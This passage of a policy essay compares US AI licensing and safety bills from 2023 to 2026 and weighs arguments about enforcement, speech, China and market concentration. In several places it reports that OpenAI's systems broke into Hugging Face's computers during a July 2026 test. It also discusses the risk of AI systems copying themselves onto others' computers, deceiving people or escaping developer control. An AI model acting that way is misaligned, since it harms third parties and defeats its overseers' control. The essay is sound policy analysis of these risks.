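Under the 2025 bill, the energy secretary would make recommendations on licensing, which had been the first item in the 2023 framework. Hawley said the testing would let Congress and the public "be better informed about potential risks", according to his office's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025). There is a good argument for testing before licensing, since Amodei had warned that rules without better measurement would be a rubber stamp. But this approach would take longer, because Congress would have to pass a second law before anyone could refuse a release on safety grounds.

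### The framework and the two bills compared

| | Blumenthal–Hawley framework (2023) | Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (2024) | AI Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A company develops a covered model | A developer wants to release a covered model | A developer starts to train, owns or substantially modifies a covered system |
| Covered systems | "Sophisticated" general-purpose models such as GPT-4, and models for high-risk uses | Models above 10²⁶ operations that are general-purpose or designed for work in biology, chemistry, nuclear or radioactive materials, or hacking | Any AI system above 10²⁶ operations |
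| Deciding body | A new independent oversight body | A new office in the Department of Commerce | The Department of Energy |
| Power to block release | Implied by the licence but not stated | Yes, if the developer has not sufficiently reduced the listed risks | Only if the developer does not participate or withholds materials |
| Power to withdraw a deployed system | None stated | None stated | None stated |
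| Penalties | No amounts; the oversight body and individuals could take companies to court | Up to $1 million a day; up to ten years in prison for knowingly releasing a prohibited model | At least $1 million a day |

Neither bill contains anything like Russell's removal rule. Under the 2024 bill, a review begins when a developer gives notice that it wants to release a model. If a model passed and later helped users make nerve agents, the under secretary would have no express power under the bill to take it off the market. The Attorney General could ask a court to enforce the act, but a company that had followed the procedure would not have broken any of its rules.

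S. 2938 comes closer to addressing Russell's concerns but does not adopt his remedy. The Secretary's plan must analyse self-replication, deception and the potential for use as a weapon. If a deployed system copied itself onto another company's computers, the department could study the incident and recommend ways to contain the system, but the developer could go on selling it. By contrast, a developer that refused to hand over its training data would owe at least $1 million a day and could no longer lawfully deploy the system.

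### Bills after the Hugging Face break-in

S. 2938 also went to the Senate Commerce Committee. Interest in it revived after OpenAI's systems broke into Hugging Face's computers in July 2026. In September, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote and saying that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Two weeks later Hawley was promoting a different bill, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. It would make companies liable for recklessly designing AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and users liable for recklessly deploying them. He summed up the principle as "if you break it, you pay for it", which was close to what he had wanted in May 2023.

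Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas unveiled the 2026 bill with the strictest permission requirement, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on 23 September. According to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, companies building advanced AI would need a federal charter, and each advanced model would need approval before release. A new cabinet department would administer the rules, and work on the most powerful systems would stop until the department was fully staffed and had written them. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence.

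This bill also comes closest to Russell's list. It would ban models that can help design nuclear or biological weapons, try to escape human oversight, or deceive people. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the department could order a dangerous system to be disconnected from the internet, modified or made inoperative. A company that violated the ban could lose its charter and have to surrender its technology for destruction, and individuals could face up to 20 years in prison. Russell's proposal was milder in that it gave a company a way to put its product back on sale. The bill went to committee and has not become law.

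The FRONTIER Act has broader support. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft in June and introduced the bill in July. A new under secretary of commerce would license independent organisations to assess AI companies, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Developers would not need permission to release a model.

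The Secretary of Commerce could, however, issue an emergency order suspending or restricting a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains that such an order could cover development and internal use as well as deployment. Unlike a recall, it could therefore apply to systems still being tested, such as those that attacked Hugging Face. But a chatbot that falsely accused a mayor of taking bribes would not meet the standard of imminent catastrophic risk, and a break-in at one company might not either.

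Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed something similar to Russell's termination mechanism. Their AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of advanced systems to maintain a way to shut those systems down. According to Crowell & Moring, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents, so the power would be available only after serious harm.

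Senate leaders were negotiating a separate bill in September. Republican majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar discussed legally requiring AI companies to take reasonable care to prevent harm. According to a Reuters report in Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could demand proof of these precautions and send government auditors to test products. The negotiators were also considering a power to block unsafe models, with a role for the federal courts. Stan (2026) noted in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would also override some state AI laws. Gold (2026) had reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce the bill as early as mid-September. After the November elections,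 Cruz still only hoped for agreement on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

Anthropic has written its own bill and shared it privately with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), large developers would have to test their models, and outside evaluators would regularly review them. The government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. To block a model, the Department of Commerce would also have to persuade a federal judge in Washington.

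Amodei's 2023 plan put the burden of proof on the developer. His company's draft would still require developers to test their models, but the government would have to prove the danger before it could stop a release. The draft is stronger than his earlier plan in that the government could also block the use of a model already on the market.

None of these bills had become law by 1 December 2026. Any of them, including S. 2938, will expire if it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act. Her new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and would add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was prepared to go ahead without him.

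## The case against licensing AI developers

Romney's veto, Sanders's charters and Anthropic's draft bill would all let the government stop a company from releasing an AI model. Many lawyers, researchers and businesses oppose giving the government that power. They made most of their arguments in 2023 and 2024, and one of the main papers they criticized was *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and co-authors, many of whom had ties to OpenAI or Google.

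Anderljung and his co-authors focused on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, which might turn out to have dangerous abilities. They wanted safety standards for these models and an authority to enforce them, possibly through licences. As Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) explain in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, a deployment licence would let a company offer a model widely once the company had shown that it met the standards. A development licence would apply earlier, because someone might steal a model or its maker might use it without ever releasing it. To get one, a company might have to guard against theft, assess the risks before training and keep a register of incidents.

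### Rules for uses instead of models

In May 2023 IBM's Christina Montgomery asked the subcommittee to regulate particular uses of AI. The same model can write a birthday poem or help a bank reject a loan application, and only the loan decision needs regulating. A rule for the model would burden both uses and might not cover a crude loan-screening program that the bank wrote itself.

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who co-founded the teaching organisation fast.ai, went further in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), arguing that a model is only a mathematical function and can't hurt anyone until somebody connects it to something. Nobody can make a pen or a computer that can't be misused, so the law punishes blackmailers rather than pen makers. Howard did accept that anyone connecting AI to sensitive infrastructure should have to disclose it, and that certain connections should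 need a safety audit first.

Opponents also think licensing models may address the wrong danger. Guha and colleagues found pointers on Wikipedia substantially similar to those that chatbots had given students in the pathogen exercise Russell cited. They thought poorly regulated laboratories might be the real source of the risk. If so, controls on laboratories and their suppliers would also stop attackers who don't use chatbots. Russell's other example, the program that generated forty thousand toxic molecules, was a specialised model that a licence for frontier models would not have covered. Anderljung and his co-authors excluded such models because they thought more targeted rules would suit them better.

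Supporters of licensing can reply that rules on how AI is used work only on users who make themselves known. Regulators can find a bank, but someone who wants to make a pathogen will not register the project, so the last practical chance to stop a model from helping may come before its release. Anderljung and his co-authors added that new abilities can be unpredictable and hard to understand without intensive testing, and that rules for particular sectors would probably miss some of the most severe risks. Howard complained that they had assumed these remaining risks without examining them. He favored securing laboratories and the machines that print DNA, though he admitted that this could be "a big job".

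Howard also claimed that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does no harm until someone uses it. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (Howard, 2024) renamed his categories as release, meaning publishing the model itself, and deployment, meaning putting it to work, which included a company's internal use. In July 2026 OpenAI's systems broke into Hugging Face's computers during a test. The test counts as a use under Howard's 2024 definition, so the break-in is consistent with his claim. But a law on uses would then have to cover what developers do inside their own laboratories, and the need to regulate that was part of the reason for proposing development licences.

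Two law professors, Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale, also focus on uses but support licensing. Their *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2024) proposes that before deploying AI in a high-risk field, a company should have to show that its system is secure, accurate, non-discriminatory, appropriate and correctable. Their plan would require permission for the bank's loan program but not for the birthday poem. Congress could therefore accept Montgomery's point about uses and still require permission in advance. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* takes a middle position, arguing that licensing alone is not enough, especially if it covers only models above a certain scale.

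### Whether licences can stop models from spreading

Less than four weeks after Altman asked the Senate to require licences, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023) that no government could enforce them. They wrote that criminals would ignore the rules, so officials would have to monitor data centres for unusually heavy computing, which gets harder as training gets cheaper. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image-recognition program to a given standard fell by a factor of 44. At that rate, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $2.3 million seven years later.

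Kapoor and Narayanan gave the example of Falcon, then one of the most capable open language models. Its developers trained it on 384 chips for 60 days, or about 553,000 chip-hours. Renting that much computing time would have cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million at the prices of the time, and Kapoor and Narayanan expected a bulk buyer to pay less than $1 million. They conceded that licensing only the most powerful models might be more practical, but thought this would "at most, buy a few years of time".

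Howard added that a trained model is a file of numbers, so a thief or a bribed employee needs to copy it only once. Large companies and most governments could afford to train their own, he argued, and volunteers could pool the graphics chips in their gaming computers, which together had more computing power than all the chips then used for AI. He concluded that enforcing the proposal by Anderljung and his co-authors would require surveillance of every computer in the world.

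All three critics also thought that wide access makes people safer. Howard wanted academic experts in computer security and biological weapons to study the best models directly, instead of leaving this to a few companies' staff. Kapoor and Narayanan warned that when thousands of apps depend on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all. If the model misjudges a job applicant, every employer could also reject that person. They restated their case in the essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), arguing that society should become more resilient to misuse instead of restricting who may have the technology.

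Russell had already conceded that nobody can police the spread of software, so he wanted computers that block unsafe programs. Howard quoted the AI policy expert Yo Shavit's warning that full enforcement through hardware would mean policing people's personal computers, which Shavit considered "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". Russell's computers might avoid this surveillance because they would check programs themselves without having to report to anyone, but their owners would still lose the freedom to run whatever they like.

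Supporters can accept that licences would delay the spread of models by only a few years and still think the delay worthwhile. Bengio's proposed laboratories could use that time to study each generation of models and prepare defences before everyone had a copy. Openness also protects people better against some dangers than others. Programmers can often fix a flaw in a web server within days, but protecting a population from a new virus takes longer.

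Anderljung and his co-authors thought it might be prudent not to publish potentially dangerous models until safe deployment was "demonstrably feasible". Howard rejected this condition because an open model could never meet it, since anyone can retrain the model for another purpose. Supporters of licensing largely agree with him about retraining, but see it as a reason not to publish the most dangerous models.

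The enforcement argument is also hard to reconcile with the critics' other complaint, that licences would let a few companies dominate the market. A rule that everyone can evade will not keep out many competitors, although it could keep out those that obey it.

### Standards, updates and staff

An inspector needs a standard. Guha and colleagues point to crash tests, which work because they imitate common car accidents. But a general-purpose model has no single use, so its developer may not know what people will do with it, and neither will the official who has to approve it.

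Developers also change their models often, and a change that fixes one fault can introduce another. The regulator would have to decide which changes need a new licence. Suppose a company updates its chatbot every month and each review takes 90 days, the limit in the 2024 Senate bill. By the time officials approve one version, the company will have three newer ones waiting. If small changes need no approval, the company can fix faults quickly, but many small changes could together turn an approved model into a very different one.

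The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has already faced this problem. It approved its first medical device with AI in 1995 and had approved 950 by August 2024, so the federal government knows how to license some kinds of AI. The FDA has begun to explore approving a limited set of future updates along with the original device, but not updates that would extend its use to a new setting or different patients.

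But each of these devices has a narrow medical purpose, and the FDA's reviews can be slow. According to figures that Guha and colleagues cite, the median review of a new drug took 2.8 years between 1986 and 1992. By 2018 the median for standard applications was about ten months, but researchers found that the agency may have saved time by relying on less evidence.

Carpenter and Ezell of Harvard concluded in *An FDA for AI?* that FDA-style approval would suit frontier AI poorly if Congress applied it too simply. A drug is a particular substance, but with an AI model it is hard to define what the product is. Carpenter (2024) also lists harms whose probability nobody can estimate, and risks that may spread from one place to another.

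The agency would need staff who could write standards, judge applications, watch for violations and revoke licences, and AI companies want to hire the same people. Its workload would probably grow, because more small models might need a licence as they catch up with large ones, and existing licences would come up for renewal.

Russell's comparison with aviation answers part of this objection, because an aviation regulator only has to judge the evidence the manufacturer produces. This reduces the agency's work, but its staff still need to recognise good evidence. Aviation regulators can rely on decades of experience with crashes, which AI regulators do not have.

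Russell also expected a new agency to bring AI experts into government. An agency that waits for perfect standards may never gain the experience to write them. Guha and colleagues suggest starting with regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try new products under a regulator's supervision. Financial technology regulators have used sandboxes to inform their rules. Stanford HAI's policy brief *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) recommends incident reporting and third-party audits under government oversight, because the government could then learn about risks without drastically increasing its capacity.

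All three July witnesses supported incident reporting, and Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill would likewise gather evidence before Congress decides on licences. The objection that the government lacks the competence to license AI developers is therefore stronger against licensing immediately than against ever doing it. Under this gradual approach, however, a dangerous model could arrive while the government is still learning.

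### Speech and research

American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that require permission before someone may speak. If computer code and a chatbot's answers count as speech, requiring a licence to publish a model looks uncomfortably like requiring one to publish a newspaper. Amodei used the term approvingly at the July hearing, when he said that in the best case tests would detect the dangers and "there's basically prior restraint". To a civil liberties lawyer, this sounds like an admission that licensing would restrain speech in this way.

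Opponents of licensing have a partial precedent. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged federal rules that required a licence to export encryption software. In 1999 an appeals court panel agreed with him that the rules were a prior restraint on speech. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before a rehearing took place.

The constitutional objection probably would not defeat every licensing law. According to *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), the First Amendment may give some protection to models' algorithms or outputs, but this "does not foreclose regulation". A licence that depended on whether a model could break into computers would be easier to defend than one that depended on the political content of its outputs. The government would also have to define clearly when a developer acquires a legal interest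 in its model, because the Constitution requires fair procedures before officials take that interest away. The second review and appeal in the 2024 bill provided some procedural protection.

Under a development licence, a newcomer would need permission before building a model as good as the best existing ones. Howard thought the board granting this permission might become the most powerful group in the world. Guha and colleagues added that licensing may make it harder for outsiders to find and expose a model's faults.

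Russell answered complaints about the burden of licensing by pointing to restaurants, which show that an industry can flourish under a permit system. But a health inspector knows what a clean kitchen looks like and has no say in the menu, so the comparison does little to reassure a researcher who fears that officials will decide which ideas she can pursue. A high threshold is a better answer. The threshold in the 2024 bill was far beyond most universities' means, so it would protect most researchers for now, though not those who want to study the largest models from the inside.

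### Existing agencies and courts

Fraud, discrimination and negligence remain illegal when they involve AI. When Senator Amy Klobuchar asked in July 2023 about criminals who clone a granddaughter's voice to get money from her grandmother, Amodei pointed out that this was already illegal, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript. The FDA already regulates medical devices, and other agencies know their own industries better than a new AI agency would. Stanford HAI warned that an AI "super-regulator" could have redundant or conflicting powers. A 2023 article in the libertarian magazine Reason argued that such a regulator could interfere in nearly every sector of the economy, because AI is a general-purpose technology.

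Guha and colleagues also recall the alarm in 2010, when the geneticist Craig Venter announced what he called the first life form to come out of a computer. Congress held a hearing, and people feared that amateurs would create dangerous pathogens at home. A later study found that most amateur biologists were still learning the basics. The episode is a warning against writing laws in a panic, but it does not show that fears about AI are also unfounded.

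Howard similarly advised governments in 2023 not to hurry. He cited two forecasters who put the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 below 1 per cent. AI progress in coding and hacking since then makes that estimate a weaker reason to wait.

Supporters answer that existing law has gaps. Klobuchar said that only about half the states had laws giving people control over the use of their name, image and voice. Russell told Blackburn that neither existing law nor existing patterns of enforcement were sufficient for AI. The larger gap concerns systems whose potential harms aren't specific to any industry. If a general-purpose model learned to copy itself onto other people's computers, the FDA would have no obvious reason to act, since the model is neither a drug nor a medical device.

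Courts can address harms that no agency covers, but usually only after the damage is done. A lawsuit may compensate the mayor whom a chatbot falsely accused of paying bribes, but a company that contributed to a pandemic could not pay for the damage. Malgieri and Pasquale argue that even for ordinary harms, after-the-fact remedies have left vulnerable people with few ways to get redress. Existing law therefore deals better with scams and biased loans than with rare catastrophes, the reason most supporters give for licensing frontier models.

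### Competition with China

Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, is one of the best-known advocates of the view that heavy AI regulation would help China, because American companies would wait for permission while Chinese ones carried on. He opposed AI licensing in 2023 and argued for light regulation again before a House subcommittee in May 2025. Guha and colleagues, who are much less hostile to regulation, also warn that very onerous licences could amount to a partial ban, which they think would worsen worries about geopolitical competition if other countries did not restrain their own developers. The United States would also find it hard to stop foreigners from building unlicensed models.

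Russell had just returned from China when he testified in July, and had talked to the main institutions working on artificial general intelligence there. He thought Americans had "slightly overstated" the threat. He said Chinese developers had mostly built copies of American systems, and the copies were not nearly as good. He had sat on a panel for China's top 50 AI start-ups and estimated that state security was the main customer of about 40 of them. He thought publication targets were ruining the country's universities. But he said China was probably investing more public money than the United States and openly intended to lead the world. These are one visitor's impressions from mid-2023 and are poor evidence of how close the two countries are now.

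A more durable reply to the China argument is that a licence could delay releases without slowing research. Suppose American companies are a year ahead and a review adds three months to each release. Their products would reach customers nine months ahead of Chinese ones instead of twelve, but the lead would not keep shrinking with each new model unless the reviews also slowed research. A development licence is more likely to slow research than a deployment licence, so the China argument is stronger against development licences.

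Licences could also protect the American lead. Anderljung and his co-authors would have made protection against theft a condition of developing a model, and a stolen model would save a Chinese laboratory far more time than an American one would lose to a three-month review. China has also required companies, since August 2023, to complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with regulators before offering many kinds of public chatbot, though much of that review concerns political content.

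### What remains of the objections when the rule is removal

Several of these arguments don't apply to Russell's 2023 rule for removing systems after a violation. The regulator acts on something a model has done, so the rule needs no threshold and no forecast of what a model might do. Researchers could train models without permission. Companies could also release models without waiting for permission, so the China argument is much weaker until the government withdraws a leading American product.

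The rule also comes closer to what Montgomery and Howard wanted, because it usually takes effect once people are using a system. Howard might still object to the penalty. If a user tricks a chatbot into giving advice on weapons, his principle would normally hold the user responsible, while Russell would take the chatbot away from everyone.

Other objections to licensing apply at least as much to removal. The agency would still need experts to investigate violations and to judge whether a company had fixed the fault. Published models are a bigger problem for removal than for licensing, because the agency could use a licence to stop a company from publishing a model but could not retrieve the copies afterwards.

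Free speech could be a serious obstacle to the defamation part of Russell's list. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), a judge had used a state law to shut down a newspaper for publishing defamatory articles. The Supreme Court struck down this use of the law as a prior restraint because it suppressed future issues as well as punishing past ones. A company whose chatbot had defamed a mayor could make the same argument, since a recall would also stop millions of lawful answers. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's answers deserve the same protection as a newspaper. The company would have a much weaker case if its system had broken into a hospital's computers, because that is conduct rather than speech.

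Russell's removal rule largely avoided the objections about standards, delay and prior restraint, but they apply in full to the barrier before release that he asked for in 2026.

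## Whether licences would favour the largest companies

Opponents of licensing fear that it would protect the companies leading the AI market. Much of the cost of a licence is the same for a company of fifty people as for one of fifty thousand, so the leaders could afford it and their challengers might not. An agency that dealt with the same few companies every day might also come to serve their interests. Supporters reply that a threshold can exempt small companies, and that private lawsuits can make up for a weak agency.

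Some supporters of licensing warned that it could favour large companies. In May 2023 Senator Peter Welch of Vermont, who wanted an agency, asked the witnesses what could go wrong with one. According to the U.S. Senate transcript, Altman warned against a burden that OpenAI could handle but a smaller company couldn't. Marcus feared an agency that only appeared to be doing something, with rules so heavy that "we just keep out the little players". Both men still wanted licences, though neither estimated what one would cost.

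### Who already controls the technology

At the July hearing, Hawley described his nightmare as AI controlled by "one or two or three corporations" that were practically governments. He then questioned Amodei about Anthropic's ownership, citing press reports that Google had invested $300 million for a stake of at least 10 per cent. Amodei agreed that this sounded broadly correct, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript. He said that Google controlled no board seats and that the relationship was mainly about hardware, since Anthropic needed chips to train its models. The investment came with a commitment to spend money on cloud computing.

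This concentration arose without any licensing law. Altman told Senator Booker that only a few companies would be able to train the most advanced models because of the resources required. Hawley's worry can therefore support arguments for or against licensing. A licence might make the leaders' position permanent, but without one, only their customers and the courts could hold them to account.

Altman saw "benefits and danger" in having so few companies, the benefit being that the government would have fewer to watch. That helps safety, but it also gives a licensing agency a reason to reject newcomers. Each one it approves is another company to inspect, and the agency takes the blame if that company causes a disaster, while nobody blames it for keeping a competitor out of the market.

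Altman also pointed to the many businesses that pay to build products on OpenAI's models. Booker doubted that this would spread power very widely, because he had heard similar promises about earlier technologies. These businesses compete with one another, but they all depend on OpenAI's models, and most could not replace them with their own.

### How much a threshold would help

The later Senate bills apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of that size takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $139 million. If a licence costs another $5 million in tests, staff and legal fees, it adds less than 4 per cent to the cost of training and is unlikely to stop a company that has already raised $139 million.

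The supporters' answer works for projects like Falcon, an open model whose developers would not have needed a licence because its training used far fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Had they needed one, the same licence would have been ruinous, because the paperwork would have cost more than five times as much as the training. Kapoor and Narayanan thought a bulk buyer of computing time could train Falcon for less than $1 million.

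A threshold works less well for a company that wants to overtake the leaders, because such a company has to cross it. Waiting for a licence may then be a bigger problem than the paperwork. An established developer can keep selling its previous model during a review, but a newcomer whose only model is under review has nothing to sell. If the newcomer spends $20 million a month, a 90-day review costs it $60 million. Drug companies face the same problem, and even the ten-month median review that the FDA had reached by 2018 would cost this newcomer $200 million. Review times alone don't show that drug approval has favoured large companies, but the cost of waiting is why a deadline for the agency may matter more to a challenger than a lower fee.

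As algorithms improve, Congress might also have to lower the threshold or base it on what a model can do. Either change would extend the rule to smaller companies, so supporters can't promise both that it will keep up with the danger and that small developers will always be exempt.

A more immediate problem was that the 2023 framework did not exempt small companies from licences for high-risk uses. A start-up with a facial recognition program would have needed a licence no matter how little computing power it used.

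### Evidence from other industries

Many American workers need a licence to do their jobs. Blair and Chung (2019), in *How Much of Barrier to Entry is Occupational Licensing?*, measured how licensing affects the number of workers by comparing places close to state boundaries, where an occupation may require a licence on one side but not on the other. This is a good design because people near the same boundary usually share much of the same local economy. Licensing reduced the supply of workers by an average of 17 to 27 per cent.

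Redbird (2017) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Occupational licensing has no effect on wages, but does increase access to occupations*. A licence could improve access if it replaced informal barriers, such as needing to know the right people, with published requirements that anyone could try to meet. An AI start-up might benefit similarly if a bank that had never heard of it trusted its licence.

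Neither study measures whether licensing reduces competition, which is what opponents of AI licensing fear most. A town that loses a fifth of its hairdressers may still have dozens of competing salons, but losing one of five leading companies would change an industry a great deal. Redbird does describe how licensing spread over a few decades from a small set of traditional professions to a broad range of occupations. An AI law with a threshold that at first covered only a handful of companies might not stay that narrow.

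Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, provides evidence of how regulation affects companies. It gave people rights over their personal data, including the right to see it and have it erased. Companies did not need a licence, so any effect on them came from the cost and risk of complying.

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. They found that the GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to leave and that the number of new apps fell by half. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, a summary of the study, reports that the number of new apps that became successful also fell, by more than 40 per cent, which suggests that the missing apps were not all ones that nobody would have used. Using a model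 of the app market, Janßen and colleagues estimated that the law would eventually reduce both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third. That estimate depends on the model's assumptions, and the study is a working paper that had not been peer reviewed.

The app study is strong evidence that compliance can discourage newcomers, but it does not show that large developers took over the market. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) examines concentration more directly. It tracks the outside technology suppliers that more than 27,000 leading websites used, such as those that place advertisements. In the week after enforcement began, websites' use of these suppliers for visitors from the European Union fell by 15 per cent. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, which the paper estimates raised market concentration by 17 per cent.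 Suppliers owned by Facebook and Google gained relative to the others.

By the end of 2018 the overall increase had disappeared, but an increase persisted among advertising suppliers, the group that regulators examined most closely. Johnson and colleagues' results therefore don't support a general claim that regulation permanently favours large companies. But a licensing agency would constantly examine AI developers, so the result for advertising suppliers is probably a better guide to the effect of licensing than the overall result.

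Licensing could also favour large companies through customers' choices, whatever a licence costs. The websites chose which suppliers to drop. Similarly, a hospital might choose an AI model from the best-known developer because it expected that company to keep its licence, even if a smaller developer had met the same standard.

The GDPR evidence counts most against licences for high-risk uses, which would apply to small companies as the GDPR did. It is weaker evidence against a licence required only for training models with at least 10²⁶ operations, because few of the app developers who gave up could have considered training such a model.

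### Lawsuits as a check on the agency

Blumenthal, who had spent most of his career in law enforcement, said in May that for every success in government regulation one could think of five failures. He warned that Congress could create ten new agencies and the companies' scientists would still "run circles around them" if the agencies lacked money and expertise.

An exchange that day showed how easily an agency might come to depend on the industry. Senator Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the rules he had proposed, and Altman said that he loved his current job. Kennedy then asked whether other people would be qualified, and Altman offered to send recommendations. The offer was not improper, but Altman's company would need a licence, and the people he recommended might be the ones issuing it.

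In July, Blumenthal proposed a private right of action to counter regulatory capture, and all three witnesses nodded. If the agency ignored complaints that a licensed chatbot was defaming people, a mayor whom it had falsely accused of taking bribes could sue without the agency's permission. The case would go to a judge who hears many kinds of cases and does not depend on AI companies for information or a future job.

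A lawsuit can also force a company to hand over internal records relevant to the case, which researchers can only request. Russell told the subcommittee that he had negotiated with a large social media platform for three years over a research collaboration before the company pulled out. An official at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development told him that he was about the tenth person with the same story.

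But lawsuits, Blumenthal's answer to capture, mainly correct an agency that is too lenient. Capture can also make an agency too strict with newcomers, which is the danger Marcus described. If officials kept a start-up waiting for a year to please its larger rivals, users would have no injury to sue over. The start-up would need a right to challenge the agency, such as the appeal and the 90-day deadlines in the 2024 Senate bill.

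Litigation has fixed costs too. Klobuchar said in May that little newspapers could not be expected to sue AI companies over their content all the time, because "they're not going to be able to keep up". Small defendants would have the same problem. A large developer can pay lawyers for years, while one serious case could bankrupt a start-up even if it won. Letting people sue would make the largest companies more accountable, but it could leave them with fewer competitors.

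Congress would also have to decide whether a licensed company could defeat a lawsuit by showing that it had followed the agency's rules. If so, a captured agency could protect companies from the lawsuits that Blumenthal wanted as a check. The 2023 framework did not address this defence.

### What the companies asked for

People who argue that large developers wanted protection from competitors usually cite OpenAI's support for licences in 2023. Altman's proposal fits that explanation. It would have exempted the models OpenAI was already selling and applied to more powerful ones, so later challengers would have needed a licence that OpenAI had not needed to become a leading developer.

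Altman's support for licensing fits a sincere concern about safety as well as it fits self-interest. He said that the regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and he told Kennedy that he had no equity in OpenAI. Marcus, often a critic of the company, sat beside Altman and said that his fears seemed sincere. These statements are weak evidence about Altman's motives, and they don't show what effects a licence would have, since a sincere person can propose a rule that benefits his company.

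Large companies disagreed about licensing, and each asked for a kind of regulation it could accept. Microsoft supported licences, while IBM preferred rules for particular uses and doubted the need for a new agency. IBM sold AI to other businesses and had no chatbot for the general public.

Anthropic's 2026 draft bill would require the government to persuade a federal judge before it could block a model. A company trying to keep out rivals would be unlikely to choose this plan, because a newcomer could release a model without permission. The draft is evidence against the idea that every leading developer wants a licence to protect its market. But Anthropic would have the same freedom to release models, so the draft doesn't show whether the company was more concerned about excessive government power or about its own convenience.

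Blumenthal suggested judging companies by whether they accept specific rules, not by general statements of support. Industries often tell Congress that they favour rules, he said, "but not those rules", and object to every actual rule. He thought the companies at the May hearing were more willing to accept regulation. A developer could prove him right by supporting provisions that would cost it money and help its competitors, such as strict deadlines for reviewing a newcomer's model or a right to sue that a licence did not block.

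### What would settle the question

Some states have passed AI safety laws that exempt small developers. Researchers could track how many companies start training models large enough to be covered, how many stay just below the threshold, and whether the largest companies' share of sales grows. A cluster of companies just below the threshold would suggest that the rules discourage growth. Simply counting the developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations would be much less informative, because the cost of training keeps that number low with or without regulation.

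Blair and Chung's method would be hard to apply to AI companies. A hairdresser works on one side of a state line, but an AI company in Texas has to follow California's rules when it sells to customers there. Researchers would have to compare companies just above and just below the threshold for an exemption, and there may be too few of them for a reliable answer.

The state laws also do not require licences, so their effects can show whether testing and reporting discourage newcomers, but not whether a licensing agency would treat newcomers fairly. Only a working licensing system could provide that evidence. Congress could require the agency to publish how long each application took, whether it succeeded and how large the company was. If new companies waited longer or failed more often than established ones with similar test results, that would be good evidence for opponents' fear that licences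 favour the largest companies.

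## Whether the threat of removal would make AI systems safer

Russell expected that a company in danger of losing its product would pay for the research needed to control it. Carmakers have faced a similar danger for decades. When a car has a safety defect, American law requires its maker to offer a free repair, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can compel a recall if the company refuses. This is milder than the rule Russell wanted, because owners keep their cars, but recalls have left a long record of how companies and customers respond.

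### Owners who ignore recalls

Blumenthal had dealt with recalls as Connecticut's attorney general. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, he told the July witnesses that recalls were a good idea but had often frustrated him because "a lot of consumers didn't do anything about it". He thought AI recalls would need "teeth" and "a cop on the AI beat".

The figures for cars support him. NHTSA's *Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) covers recalls between 2010 and 2022. By the fifth quarterly report after a repair became available, about 61 per cent of the vehicles recalled by major manufacturers had received it. The rate excludes vehicles that had been exported or scrapped, and NHTSA cannot verify the manufacturers' counts.

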